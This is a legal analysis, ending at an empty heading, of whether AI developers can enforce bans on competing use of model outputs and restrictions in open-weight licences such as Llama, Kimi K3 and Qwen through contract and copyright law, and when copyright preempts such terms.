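Some promises about land bind later owners. If two neighbours have properly recorded an agreement not to build above two storeys, someone who buys one of the houses may have to respect it despite never having promised anything. An AI developer would like its ban on competing uses to follow a model's answers in the same way, so that it binds a rival who obtains them in a dataset.

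Courts have occasionally let the terms on goods and software bind later users. Henderson and Lemley explain that these cases generally involve terms attached to a specific object or program, which "pop up to bind downstream users". In ProCD, for example, a second-hand buyer would have had to accept the same on-screen licence as the first buyer. The second buyer would arguably have made a new agreement, so the case departs less than it seems to from the ordinary rule that contracts bind only their parties.

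A chatbot's answer is plain text, so people can pass it on without the next reader having to agree to any terms. Henderson and Lemley note that OpenAI does not attach a contract to its outputs that stays with them when they are shared. They also doubt that there is any property to which a restriction on using the outputs could attach. Courts dislike restrictions on what people outside a contract do with things the plaintiff doesn't own.

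A restriction that travelled with the text would also raise a practical problem, because it would bind people who had no way of finding out about it. Much the same unfairness makes courts wary of browsewrap. A house stays where it is, and a buyer can check the public records for restrictions, but a chatbot's answer can be in hundreds of datasets at once, after people have edited it, translated it or mixed it with human writing. Henderson and Lemley report that workers who prepare data for AI companies add model outputs to datasets without telling anyone.

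Such a restriction would suit weights better, because they are identifiable files that a licence can accompany. But weights don't display anything, and anyone can write a program that runs them without showing the licence.

### Shortening the chain

Developers can reduce these problems by choosing their customers more carefully. Variant expects US laboratories to limit public access to their newest models and focus on selling to businesses. The developer would then always have a direct customer to hold responsible, and could use flow-down clauses to require that customer to restrict its own users.

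This would help with the first part of the chain. The developer could require the company behind the homework app to impose the competing-use ban on its pupils and to give the developer the right to enforce it. Businesses are also easier to identify than individuals and more likely to be able to pay damages. But the developer would give up sales to the public.

Selling only to businesses would do much less about the public dataset, because businesses put a model's answers into web pages, emails and computer code, where strangers can copy them. A developer could negotiate a contract that made the outputs confidential, so that publishing them would be a breach. A bank that used the model only for internal reports might accept that term, but a newspaper that wanted to print the model's outputs could not.

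## Copyright and open-weight licences

A copyright owner can sue people with whom it has no contract, so copyright could give developers a claim that contract law doesn't. If Meta has a copyright in Llama's weights, somebody who runs a reposted copy without a licence from Meta may be infringing it. Open-source programmers have relied on copyright in this way for decades. Many developers of open-weight models have borrowed the approach, but it works only if copyright covers what they are licensing.

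### How an open-source licence gets its force

An open-source licence lets everyone copy a program on certain conditions, such as keeping the authors' names in every copy. Anyone who copies it without meeting those conditions infringes the copyright.

*Jacobsen v. Katzer* concerned DecoderPro, a free program for configuring model trains. Robert Jacobsen managed the group that wrote it. Matthew Katzer's company used parts of DecoderPro in a competing program but left out the authors' names, the copyright notices and any description of its changes, all of which the licence required. Katzer argued that these requirements were only promises, and that Jacobsen had no economic interest to protect because he gave the software away.

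The Federal Circuit rejected both arguments. The licence allowed copying "provided that" users met its requirements, and under California law those words usually create a condition. The requirements also had economic value, because the notices led users back to Jacobsen's project, where some might help improve the program. Katzer said he had already stopped using the code, but the court sent the case back for the trial judge to reconsider whether to grant an injunction.

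A contract claim might have been worth very little to Jacobsen, since both sides admitted that there might be no way to calculate damages for breach. An injunction was easier to obtain in copyright cases, because Ninth Circuit law at the time let judges presume that infringement caused irreparable harm.

A developer can't make every restriction a condition just by writing "provided that" in front of it. Henderson and Lemley cite *MDY v. Blizzard* (2010), a dispute over software that played the game World of Warcraft automatically. The Ninth Circuit held that breaking a licence term infringes copyright only if the term is connected to one of the owner's exclusive rights, such as copying or distribution. Otherwise a software company could turn any conduct it disliked into infringement.

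A requirement to include the licence with every copy passes this test fairly easily because it regulates distribution, but a ban on using a model to give medical advice does not, because copyright gives nobody control over medical advice. The developer would have to argue that running the model copies it into the computer's memory and that permission to make that copy depends on what the user does next, and the *MDY* decision makes that argument difficult.

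### Copyright in outputs

US copyright requires a human author. In 2023 guidance that Henderson and Lemley discuss, the US Copyright Office compared a prompt to the instructions a client gives a commissioned artist. If someone asks for a poem about copyright law in the style of Shakespeare, the system chooses the rhymes and the words, so the Office won't register the poem. A federal court also required a human author in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2023), and an appeals court upheld that decision in 2025.

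A developer could reply that it is the human author, because its staff chose the examples that gave the model its style. But the staff made those choices before anyone asked for the poem, without knowing it would exist. If an answer has a human author, Henderson and Lemley think it is more likely to be the user, who may have written a long and creative prompt or reworked the result. The Copyright Office took a similar view of *Zarya of the Dawn*, a graphic novel with AI-generated pictures. It registered the book as a compilation but refused to protect the individual images.

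On this view, the developer might at most receive a licence to the user's copyright. It would have no copyright of its own in the answers with which to enforce a ban on competing use, so it would have to rely on the user's promise.

### Copyright in weights

The case for protecting weights is stronger. US courts protect object code, the ones and zeros that a computer runs, even though people can't read it. Someone who downloads Llama makes an exact copy of the whole file, much as a software pirate does. Developers also have some creative control over what a model becomes. Henderson and Lemley mention researchers who trained models to take particular political viewpoints.

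Henderson and Lemley reject the comparison between model weights and object code. Object code reflects what a person wrote, because a compiler translates it from a programmer's source code. Nobody writes the weights, which are billions of numbers that training adjusts automatically. A developer who picks the training data has no more control over any one weight than a user has over the exact words of a model's answer.

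Like McCabe, they think weights fall under copyright's exclusion of systems and methods. Michael Dolan, who runs legal programmes at the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports open-source projects, regards weights as just data. "There's not copyrightable works in there," he says in TechTarget's *A legal minefield*.

Developers may have a stronger argument if they compare weights to a photograph. A photographer doesn't decide the colour of each dot, but the Supreme Court held in 1884 that a photograph can have an author because the photographer chooses the pose, the light and the setting. A developer similarly chooses the data and the training method, and lets a machine do the rest. But a viewer can see the photographer's choices in the picture, whereas nobody can tell what a developer meant to express by looking at a file of weights. A judge who accepted the comparison would still have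 to decide whether copyright's exclusion of systems and methods applies to weights.

Henderson and Lemley conclude that weights are "likely to be unprotectable in most cases". They are probably right, but some doubt remains. Meta's takedown requests over Llama might have tested the question, but Meta dropped them after people contested them.

### Copyright in training data and software

A developer could instead claim copyright in its selection of training data and argue that the weights are a compressed version of that collection. US law protects a compilation if selecting or arranging its contents took at least a little creativity, but this protection doesn't extend to the contents themselves.

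Henderson and Lemley doubt that most training sets qualify for copyright. Taking everything available on the internet is not a creative selection, and many developers start from the same public collection, Common Crawl, and filter it automatically. A developer who decided carefully what to leave out might have a narrow copyright in the dataset. Even then, the developer would have to show that the model was substantially similar to the dataset, and a model's weights are numbers that seldom resemble the material it was trained on.

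Models do memorise some passages. A study of an early version of GitHub's coding assistant found that it recited training material about once for every ten weeks that one person used it. A developer could write some text, train its model to memorise it, and argue that anyone who copies the weights also copies the text. Henderson and Lemley think developers are unlikely to try this, because the argument would help authors who sue AI companies and claim that models contain copies of their work.

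Copyright is most secure in the software that runs a model, because people wrote it, but users can usually run the weights with other software. For example, the download page for *Kimi-K3*, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, has instructions for running it in several programs, including two popular open-source ones.

A developer could publish weights in a format that only its own software could read. Henderson and Lemley expect that others would soon write compatible software and that the law would generally let them. They rely on *Google v. Oracle* (2021), in which the Supreme Court held that Google's copying of part of a software interface was fair use.

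### Protection of weights outside the US

Henderson and Lemley cite scholars who find similar obstacles to copyright in weights under Canadian and EU law. But the EU has a database right, which US law lacks. This right protects a substantial investment in collecting, checking or presenting data, and doesn't require creativity.

The database right might cover some training sets, but it fits weights poorly. EU law defines a database as a collection of independent items that people can access individually, and a single weight means nothing without the others. Only makers based in the EU can hold the right, so most American and Chinese developers could not claim it for what they produce at home.

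The Linux Foundation responded to this uncertainty with OpenMDW, a standard licence for AI models. LexBlog explains that it grants permission under copyright, patent, database and trade secret law, and places no restrictions on outputs. If some of those rights turn out not to exist, users lose nothing, because the licence is meant to permit almost any use. A restrictive licence would then be unenforceable against people who never accepted it.

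### Meta's Llama licence

Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* (2025) does not depend entirely on copyright. It grants permission under Meta's "intellectual property or other rights", without specifying which rights cover the weights. It is also a contract, which users accept by clicking "I Accept" or, according to its text, by using or distributing any part of the model. If copyright does not protect the weights, Meta can still sue users who clicked "I Accept" and then broke the contract's terms, unless copyright law overrides the contract.

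Some of the terms would work better than others as copyright conditions. One clearly limits the permission itself. A company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users in the month before Meta released Llama 4 must ask Meta for a licence, and it has no permission to use the model until Meta agrees. The count includes users of all the company's products, even those unrelated to Llama. But the date is fixed, so a start-up that reaches a billion users later doesn't need Meta's approval.

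Anyone who distributes Llama, or a product containing it, must also supply the licence and prominently display "Built with Llama". Meta says in its *Troubleshooting & FAQ* that a mention on the last page of a four-page article isn't prominent enough. These duties resemble the ones Jacobsen enforced, because they apply when someone distributes the licensed material.

Meta used to forbid people to train other models on Llama's outputs, and TechTarget still lists a ban on training competing models among the licence's restrictions. Since Llama 3.1, however, Meta has allowed such training if the name of any resulting model the user distributes begins with "Llama". As Meta acknowledges, the new model might contain no part of Llama. Its maker would then be distributing nothing in which Meta could have a copyright, so the naming rule would rest only on the maker's promise. Trademark law doesn't help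 much either, since it can stop people from using the name "Llama" but can't require them to use it.

Some other open-weight licences have kept a competing-use ban. Stability AI's 2024 licence for the image model Stable Diffusion 3 Medium forbade using the model or its outputs to create or improve any other foundation model (a general-purpose model that people adapt for many tasks). The law firm Cooley warns businesses in *Unlocking the Weights* that some licences still contain such terms. These bans have the same weakness as Meta's naming rule when a rival trains only on outputs.

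The Llama licence also incorporates a use policy. Meta gives the example of an electricity company using Llama to help manage a city's grid, which the policy prohibits. Under *MDY*, a court would probably treat the prohibition as a promise, because managing a grid is not one of copyright's exclusive rights.

By contrast, Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* gives individuals and companies based in the EU no rights in Llama 4's multimodal models, which handle images as well as text. An EU company that copied one of these models would infringe Meta's copyright, if Meta holds copyright in it. But an American company may let its developers in Europe work with the models, and European customers may use the resulting products.

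Meta still maintains its older licences, though an August 2026 edit to the Llama 3 licence changed only web addresses, according to ConductAtlas' *Change record* (2026). Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) reports that Meta released Muse Glimmer, a smaller model, the same month under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence. Saini's *Meta’s Bold Open-Weight Bet Is Meant to Muse Developers* (2026) reports that Amanda Brock, who heads the industry group OpenUK, noted that this licence has no commercial restrictions.

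### Revenue thresholds in Chinese licences

Chinese developers have moved in the opposite direction with their largest models. Moonshot released Kimi K2 in July 2025 under a permissive open-source licence, but added a requirement that any commercial product with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue display the model's name (quoted in Willison 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*).

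Moonshot AI kept that rule for Kimi K3 in July 2026 and added a much stricter one. It applies to companies that sell access to models in a way that gives customers meaningful control over the inputs, parameters or training data, as an API typically does. If such a company and its affiliates earn more than $20 million in any 12 months, it needs a separate agreement with Moonshot before making any commercial use of K3.

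The $20 million threshold includes revenue unrelated to Kimi, so a cloud company with sales of $5 billion would need an agreement even if it expected to earn only $10,000 from K3. The technology blog Interconnected calls the threshold "comically low", because almost every cloud platform that resells models already exceeds it. Companies can still use K3 internally without an agreement, and the rule doesn't cover finished products in which the model only powers particular features.

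Alibaba, the Chinese company behind the Qwen models, has adopted similar terms. eWeek's *Alibaba Releases Qwen3.8-27B Under Apache 2.0 as Max Model Adds Licensing Limits* reports that it released a smaller model under Apache 2.0 but put its largest under a custom licence. The custom licence also covers "AI work assistants", which are products mainly for coding or office work. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* reports that the licence's naming thresholds match Moonshot's. The Qwen Community License 1.0, which a user posted on the page for another model, has no revenue threshold for the separate licence.

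| Model or licence | Who needs a separate licence or agreement | Who must display the model's name |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 | Companies with over 700 million monthly users just before its release | Anyone who distributes it or a product containing it |
| Kimi K2 | Nobody | Products with over 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue |
| Kimi K3 | Sellers of model access with over $20 million in revenue in any 12 months | As for Kimi K2 |
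| Qwen3.8-Max | Sellers of model access or work assistants with over $50 million in revenue in any 12 months | As for Kimi K2 |
| Qwen Community License 1.0 | Sellers of model access or work assistants, whatever their revenue | As for Kimi K2 |

Some companies have made agreements with Moonshot. The newsletter Exploring ChatGPT, citing Reuters, says that Moonshot has sought up to 30 per cent of revenue in some deals. Chinasoft International, a Chinese IT company, disclosed a revenue-sharing arrangement, and the head of the American cloud company DigitalOcean confirmed a commercial agreement. Alibaba also wants a share of revenue, but Forkast reports that the company has not settled on a rate.

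These deals are the best evidence that an open-weight licence can bring in money even when its copyright basis is doubtful. They are little help in predicting how a court would rule, because a cloud company might pay to avoid a lawsuit, to get technical help, or to stay on good terms with the maker of the next model.

The Moonshot AI licence would be harder to enforce against a reseller that refused to negotiate. It grants permission "subject to the following conditions", which is good wording for a copyright claim. But unlike Meta's licence, it has no clause in which the user agrees to be bound. If copyright doesn't cover the weights, Moonshot would have to persuade a court that the reseller had accepted the terms by its conduct. The licence also doesn't specify a governing law, whereas Meta's specifies California law. If a reseller signs a separate agreement, Moonshot has an ordinary contract,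 which depends less on copyright.

### Responsible AI licences

Some licences let people use a model free of charge but forbid harmful uses. The best-known family is OpenRAIL, short for Open and Responsible AI Licenses. An OpenRAIL licence for an early version of Stable Diffusion, for example, forbade using the model to give medical advice. Developers also cite use restrictions in policy debates. When a US government agency asked in 2024 about the risks of open models, Meta pointed to the high-risk uses that its Llama 2 policy prohibited.

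Even if copyright protected weights, many of these restrictions would face the same difficulty as Meta's rule on electricity grids. They therefore depend largely on promises, which OpenRAIL licences are meant to pass from one user to the next. Anyone who redistributes a model under Open RAIL-M, a version for AI models, must include the use restrictions in the next user's agreement as "an enforceable provision".

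In *Open RAIL-M Is More Unclear Than Scary*, the lawyer Kyle Mitchell points out that the licence doesn't specify who can enforce its terms. Suppose BigScience, a research project that helped create the licence, publishes a model. Another company improves it, and someone uses the improved version to harass a person online. Mitchell can't tell from the licence whether the victim or BigScience could sue the harasser, or whether the company that improved the model has to. A stronger licence could give victims the right to sue and require developers to report suspected violations. Mitchell adds that even an imperfect threat of legal action deters some people, mainly those who are identifiable and have something to lose.

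Developers have made little use of that threat. According to Henderson and Lemley, licences for open image models almost universally ban making sexual images of real people without their consent. Many people have used the models to do this, but Henderson and Lemley found no case in which a developer had sued over it. In August 2024, the San Francisco City Attorney sued the owners of websites that used modified open models to make such images. The suit relied on California's unfair competition statute and did not require proof that anyone held a copyright or had agreed to a licence. Henderson and Lemley prefer this approach because they think legislatures, not companies, should decide which uses of AI are unlawful.

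### California's AI Transparency Act

California has tried to combine a statute with private licences. According to Henderson and Lemley, the 2024 text of its AI Transparency Act requires covered developers to put hidden disclosures in AI-generated content so that others can identify and trace it. If a developer licenses its system, the contract must require the licensee to keep the system capable of adding these disclosures. If the developer discovers that a licensee has removed this capability, it must revoke the licence within 96 hours, and the licensee must then stop using the system.

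Suppose a company licenses an image model and strips out the code that adds a hidden mark to its images. The developer has 96 hours from finding out to revoke the licence. If the model runs on the developer's servers, the developer can simply close the account. If the company already has the weights, it can keep running them after the licence ends. That would infringe copyright only if the company had needed permission to run them in the first place.

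The Act partly fills this gap. Because the duty to stop comes from the statute, a licensee that doesn't stop breaks the law whether or not anyone has a copyright in the weights. But the Act does this only for disclosures. It doesn't turn the weights into property or help enforce a revenue threshold, a naming rule or a competing-use ban in the same document. People who download a reposted copy without its licence might also escape the duty to stop by arguing that they aren't licensees.

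The revocation rule also fits badly with standard open-source licences. Apache 2.0, for example, describes its copyright permission as irrevocable. A developer covered by the Act would therefore have to add its own terms or use a different licence.

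## When copyright law overrides a contract

A customer who agrees to a competing-use ban and then breaks it can still win in court, because federal copyright law sometimes overrides a promise about copying. In the United States, state law governs contracts, but the Constitution makes federal law prevail when the two conflict, which lawyers call preemption. Preemption is a particular risk for AI developers because they rely on contracts most where copyright probably doesn't protect them. If Congress left some material free for everyone to copy, a court might not let a company prohibit that copying through its terms of service.

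### Express and conflict preemption

In express preemption, Congress writes the rule into the statute. According to the law firm Loeb & Loeb's summary of a recent case, *Reddit, Inc. v. Anthropic PBC*, section 301 of the Copyright Act overrides a state-law claim only if the work comes within the subject matter of copyright and the right the plaintiff asserts is equivalent to one of copyright's exclusive rights. Those are mainly the rights to copy, adapt, distribute, and publicly perform or display a work.

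Most courts decide whether the rights are equivalent by looking for an "extra element", something the plaintiff must prove that a copyright owner would not. The extra element has to make the claim different in kind. If a state let people sue over "deliberate copying", the plaintiff would have to prove intent, but the claim would still be about copying. Henderson and Lemley cite a ruling that proof of awareness or intent is not enough. A claim that someone broke into an office to photograph a manuscript is different, because the break-in is wrong even if no copying follows.

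Material can fall within copyright's subject matter without being protected by copyright. In 2001 the Sixth Circuit wrote that preemption covers more material than copyright protects. Congress left facts, ideas and methods unprotected so that the public could use them, and that choice would have little effect if state law could give them equivalent protection.

A developer therefore can't avoid preemption by conceding that nobody has copyright in its model's outputs. A chatbot's answer is text, so it probably falls within copyright's subject matter even if it has no human author. The developer could end up with neither a copyright claim nor a contract claim.

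Model weights are harder to classify. If a court regarded them as a method, the developer could cite *Dunlap v. G&L Holding Group* (2004), in which the Eleventh Circuit held that ideas fall outside copyright's subject matter and let a claim over taken ideas proceed. The Ninth Circuit holds that ideas fall within copyright's subject matter once somebody has written them down or recorded them. Henderson and Lemley think *Dunlap* contradicts the statute and hope other courts will ignore it.

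Under conflict preemption, which doesn't depend on section 301, a court asks whether enforcing state law would be an obstacle to what Congress was trying to achieve. Rub's *X Corp. v. Bright Data is the Decision We've Been Waiting For* describes a two-step version of this test from *In re Jackson*, a 2020 Second Circuit case. The court first looks at the interests behind the state-law claim, because a claim that serves the same interests as copyright is more likely to fail. It then considers how much the claim would interfere with the federal copyright system.

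Rub, a law professor at Ohio State University, thinks courts should have been asking all along whether a contract undermines copyright's policies. Rub finds it odd to ask whether the contract resembles copyright, and considers that question much less important. Even so, courts have mostly applied the express test, which depends on that resemblance.

### ProCD v. Zeidenberg

Matthew Zeidenberg, who resold ProCD's telephone listings in breach of its licence, also argued that copyright law preempted the licence. The Seventh Circuit disagreed, even though Zeidenberg had signed nothing and had no chance to negotiate. Judge Frank Easterbrook held that contract rights are not equivalent to copyright because a contract, unlike a copyright, binds only its parties. On this view, the agreement itself is always an extra element that a copyright claim does not require, so section 301 of the Copyright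 Act almost never defeats a contract claim.

Many courts have followed *ProCD*. In 2017 Rub counted the Fifth, Seventh, Ninth, Eleventh and Federal Circuits on that side. But Easterbrook didn't rule on conflict preemption. The parties had argued it, and according to Henderson and Lemley, he could not properly decide the case without addressing it. Courts that follow *ProCD* on section 301 may therefore still be free to apply the conflict test.

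Easterbrook's distinction is also less convincing when hundreds of millions of people must accept the same ban before they can use an online service, because a right against that many customers starts to look like a right against the world.

### ML Genius v. Google

The Second Circuit took a different approach in *ML Genius v. Google* (2022). Genius runs a website where music fans transcribe song lyrics. It accused Google of taking those transcriptions through an intermediary and displaying them in search results, reducing visits to Genius's site. Genius didn't own the copyright in the lyrics, and Google maintained that it had paid the owners for the right to display them. Genius sued for breach of its terms of service, which restricted copying from the site.

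The court held that copyright law preempted the claim because Genius was trying to control the reproduction and adaptation of lyrics, and the Copyright Act already gives that control to copyright owners. A promise not to copy did not make this a different kind of right. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2023, according to a memorandum by the law firm Skadden, so the disagreement with the Seventh Circuit remains.

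The *Genius* ruling is an unpublished order, so it is not binding precedent even in the Second Circuit. But the same court had reasoned similarly in a published 2019 decision, *Universal Instruments v. Micro Systems Engineering*.

Henderson and Lemley consider *Genius* "almost exactly the same scenario" as distillation. In both, a company uses standard terms to stop a rival from reusing text that the company doesn't own. The comparison is good but not perfect, because Google showed the lyrics to the public, whereas a developer that distils a model copies its answers into a training set and then releases a new model. A court could distinguish the cases by saying that a competing-use ban restricts what people build, not what they copy. The developer would reply that nobody can train on the answers without copying them.

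### X Corp. v. Bright Data

Bright Data, the scraping company that defeated Meta's contract claims in January 2024, won again in May on much broader grounds. X Corp., which runs the social network formerly called Twitter, had sued it for scraping public posts and selling both the data and scraping tools. X's terms left users with the rights in their posts and gave X only a non-exclusive licence. They also banned scraping without X's written consent. X sold access to the same data through an API.

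In *X Corp. v. Bright Data Ltd*, Judge William Alsup of the Northern District of California dismissed X's claims about Bright Data getting into its computer systems because X had not described any real damage. He dismissed the claims about copying and selling the data because they conflicted with federal copyright law. Skadden notes that Alsup thought X's terms could bind a sophisticated company that knew about them, so X's problem was not a lack of agreement.

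Alsup found that X was building "its own private copyright system", which interfered with copyright law in several ways. Users owned their posts and had the right to decide whether others could copy them, but the terms would have given X a veto. The terms also banned copying that would have been fair use, the doctrine that permits some copying without the owner's consent. And they restricted material that Congress had left free for anyone to use, such as user names and counts of likes.

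The judge accepted that state law could protect other interests, such as privacy, without conflicting with copyright. But he did not believe X was protecting privacy, because it was willing to let people copy the posts "so long as it gets paid", as Courthouse News quotes him. He also distinguished X's standard terms from a contract negotiated at arm's length between two sophisticated parties.

X tried again. It stressed that it claimed no copyright in users' posts, and argued that copyright law could not conflict with restrictions on follower lists and similar data, because nobody has copyright in those. In a second order, *X Corp. v. Bright Data Ltd* (N.D. Cal. 2024), Alsup held that these concessions confirmed that X's claims conflicted with copyright law. He compared X to a historian whose manuscript combines other people's quotations, raw facts and the historian's own words. If a second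 historian copies only the quotations and facts, the first has no remedy, however long the research took.

The first historian might, however, have a claim if the second had obtained the manuscript unlawfully. X now alleged that Bright Data had used fake accounts and millions of changing internet addresses to get past X's limits, and it described the burden on its servers in much more detail. Alsup applied the same distinction. He let the claims about access proceed, including one for breach of contract, but again refused to allow the claims about copying.

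The decision is awkward for any company that restricts data it doesn't own. A company can often fix badly drafted terms, but Rub points out that it can't escape a conflict with federal law by rewriting them or by choosing another state's law. The law firm Davis Polk sees nothing in Alsup's reasoning that limits it to scraping.

Still, one trial judge issued both orders, and other judges don't have to follow them. Rub, who welcomed the first, doubted that it would settle even that case. After the second order, Bright Data responded in December 2024 with counterclaims that included antitrust claims, according to *Catching Up on the Heavyweight Scraping Battle Between X and Bright Data* (2025) on Eric Goldman's blog.

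### Reddit v. Anthropic

Another judge in the same district was more receptive to contract claims. Reddit, the discussion site, sued Anthropic in a California state court in June 2025 for allegedly scraping users' posts to train Claude. Reddit brought five claims under state law, including breach of contract, and none under copyright law. Anthropic moved the case to federal court, arguing that these were really copyright claims, which only federal courts can hear. On 30 March 2026 Judge Trina Thompson sent the case back to state court.

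Thompson applied the express test to each claim. She agreed with Anthropic that Reddit's posts fall within the subject matter of copyright, but found an extra element in every claim. Loeb & Loeb report that, for the contract claim, she pointed to terms restricting access to Reddit's service and protecting its systems from damage. Crowell & Moring's *Northern District of California Court Holds State Tort and Contract Claims Not Preempted* (2026) adds that she thought the ban on commercial scraping went beyond the duties copyright imposes.

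Thompson's reasoning could help developers enforce their own terms. She relied on restrictions on both "the method and purpose of access", as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Reddit Gets Anthropic AI Scraping Suit Sent Back to State Court* (2026). Anthropic's ban on competing uses by business customers also restricts the purpose of access, so Anthropic might one day cite this decision even though it lost.

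But the ruling settled only which court would hear the case. A defendant normally can't move a lawsuit to federal court just by raising a federal defence, because the plaintiff's claim determines which court has jurisdiction. The narrow exception is complete preemption, in which federal law displaces a state claim so thoroughly that courts treat it as federal from the start. Reddit called this a "disfavored" way into federal court, according to Bloomberg Law's *Reddit Insists Anthropic AI-Scraping Suit Isn’t A Copyright Case* (2025). Thompson's decision meant Anthropic couldn't use the exception.

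Anthropic can still raise preemption as an ordinary defence in state court. In *Whitman v. Raley's* (1989), the Ninth Circuit held that a federal judge's refusal to find complete preemption doesn't bind a state court considering that defence. Anthropic can also argue conflict preemption there, which would not have been enough on its own to move the case to federal court. The state judge will probably give Thompson's opinion some weight because it applies the section 301 test to each claim. But Thompson was ruling on allegations that Reddit has yet to prove.

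*Data Scraping Opinion Implications for AI and Open Source Copyright Issues* (Meeker, 2024) describes a similar dispute over open-source software. The Software Freedom Conservancy, a non-profit, sued the television maker Vizio for a court order to release source code, as an open-source licence required. It did not ask for damages. Vizio tried to move the case to federal court and failed. An order to perform a promise is mainly a contract remedy and is almost unheard of in copyright law, so the suit looks less like a copyright claim presented as a contract claim. Meeker suggests that Alsup's conflict approach could still give defendants in such cases a new argument, because open-source licences are also standard terms offered to everyone.

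Where a lawsuit is filed can change the result. In 2026 a federal judge in Manhattan ruled on Reddit's suit against SerpApi, which sells a scraping tool, and Perplexity, an AI company that allegedly used the tool to collect Reddit posts from Google's search results. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit Inc. v. SerpApi LLC* (2026), the judge held that copyright law preempted Reddit's claims for unjust enrichment and unfair competition. The judge reasoned that bypassing Google's barriers to automated access did not make those claims different in kind from copyright infringement.

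Thompson had let a similar unjust enrichment claim proceed, partly because Reddit alleged that Anthropic bypassed technical safeguards. But Reddit brought no contract claim in the New York case, so the ruling there doesn't show how a Manhattan court would treat a promise about access.

### How four kinds of AI term would fare

No court has decided whether copyright law preempts an AI developer's competing-use ban, so the following table is a prediction. It assumes that the customer agreed to the terms and that they are otherwise valid.

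| Term | *ProCD* approach | Second Circuit approach | Alsup's conflict test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competing-use ban | Survives | Probably fails if it targets the copying of outputs | Probably fails in standard terms; stronger if negotiated |
| Access term | Survives | Probably survives | Survives |
| Non-commercial term | Survives | Doubtful, though a promise to pay is safer | Doubtful |
| Harmful-use term | Survives | Probably survives | Probably survives if the suit is really about the harm |

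**Competing-use bans.** Henderson and Lemley think bans on competing use are the terms most likely to fail. Their exact wording could matter under the express test. OpenAI's ban on using outputs to develop competing models is close to a ban on copying, since training on outputs requires copying them. Anthropic's ban is further from copyright because it also covers customers who use Claude to plan or test a rival product without copying anything, although a broad ban on competition may create problems under other laws.

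Henderson and Lemley are probably a little too confident in believing that, under the conflict test, a competing-use ban "checks off every box" in Alsup's opinion. X's terms let it control posts that belonged to other people, whereas a ChatGPT user who owns an answer has personally promised not to use it to compete. Fair use is also less relevant if the answer has no copyright, because nobody needs a defence to copy it. And Alsup was concerned about information already open to all, while a chatbot writes its answers for a particular customer.

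Alsup's objection to fencing off unprotected material does apply, and it may be enough on its own to preempt the ban. A developer would have a stronger case if it had negotiated the ban with another large company, perhaps in return for a lower price. Rub agrees that the case against preemption is much stronger for a negotiated contract, because the state then has an interest in letting people make their own bargains.

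Terms that govern access, such as a promise to give true account details or not to resell access, are not about copying. Alsup let X's access-based contract claim proceed once X had alleged enough damage, and Thompson also relied on access restrictions. A developer that catches a rival using thousands of false accounts would therefore do better to sue over the accounts than over the training.

Some clauses fall between the two categories. OpenAI forbids individuals from extracting outputs automatically. Alsup refused to enforce X's similar ban on scraping insofar as it restricted copying and selling data, but he treated the evasion of X's rate limits as a matter of access. OpenAI could bring a similar claim against someone who used automated extraction to get past its limits, but would have more difficulty with someone who used a script to save answers slowly.

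**Non-commercial terms.** *ProCD* upheld a non-commercial term, so courts that follow it would almost certainly allow one on model weights. In other courts, the developer might present the term as a price by making research use free and charging businesses. Even courts that take a strict view of section 301 have enforced promises to pay, because copyright itself does not include a right to be paid. In *Forest Park Pictures v. USA Network* (2012), the Second Circuit allowed a claim for breach of such a promise to proceed.

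A flat ban on commercial use differs from a promise to pay, however, because it excludes businesses at any price. Henderson and Lemley argue that a company that wants payment could ask for it. If a cloud company signs an agreement to share its revenue from Kimi K3 with Moonshot, for example, Moonshot can sue for the money. Asking for payment would help less under the conflict test, because Alsup held X's wish for payment against the company.

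**Harmful-use terms.** A ban on using a model to impersonate people protects their privacy and reputations, and a ban on using it to write malicious code protects the public, so courts can easily see both as different in kind from copyright. Henderson and Lemley compare such terms to the claim in *Downing v. Abercrombie & Fitch* (2001), in which a clothing company used a photograph of surfers in its advertising, named them and sold T-shirts like the ones they wore. The Ninth Circuit let the surfers' claim proceed because the company had done more than republish a photograph.

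Copyright law would override some rules about responsible use. Midjourney, which makes an image generator, once warned users that if they infringed someone else's intellectual property and that cost the company money, it would collect money from them. Henderson and Lemley think a suit under that term would closely resemble the one in *Genius*, because Midjourney would be using a contract to police copying.

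A developer also can't save a commercial claim from preemption by mentioning a public benefit. When X returned to court, it argued that its terms protected users' privacy and kept data away from bad actors. Alsup replied that X was not suing over either. Anthropic argues that distilled models may lack its safeguards, and a judge who followed Alsup would ask whether Anthropic was suing to prevent that danger or to recover lost sales.

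### Developers' own use of other people's work

AI developers trained their models on enormous quantities of other people's writing, often without permission, and many defend this in court as fair use. But they forbid others to train on their models' output. Henderson and Lemley call this an "uncomfortable asymmetry". They argue that if it is fair to learn from somebody's work to make something new, it should also be fair to learn from a chatbot's output, which has a weaker claim to copyright protection than a novel does.

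Developers can consistently hold that the law lets people train on text unless they have agreed not to. Fair use is a defence to copyright infringement, and it doesn't release people from their promises. A company that copied an openly available web page may have promised the page's owner nothing, whereas a ChatGPT customer accepted OpenAI's terms in return for the service.

But a developer that gives this answer must accept the same answer when a website sues it for breach of contract. In the Reddit case, Anthropic argued that there was "no qualitative difference" between copyright claims and Reddit's state-law claims, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Tries to Keep Reddit Scraping Row in Federal Court*. That argument would also weaken Anthropic's own competing-use ban. Courts usually hold parties to an earlier argument only if it succeeded, and Anthropic lost, so it could probably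 take the opposite position in a later case, though its opponent would certainly quote the earlier argument.

The answer is also a better defence against a charge of hypocrisy than against preemption. A court applying the conflict test would still ask whether standard terms can remove, for the whole public, a freedom that copyright law leaves open. The fact that each person clicked to accept the terms does not answer that question.

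Henderson and Lemley suspect that this helps explain why developers have been slow to sue. A company that scrapes the web gains if courts decide that copyright law overrides most bans on scraping, because it then has to win only on fair use. If it sues a rival for breaching its terms, it either loses or helps establish a rule that websites can use against it. Their example is YouTube. AI companies have reportedly scraped its videos in breach of its terms, but its owner Google, which itself depends on scraping, had not sued when Henderson and Lemley wrote.

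### Unprotected databases in Europe

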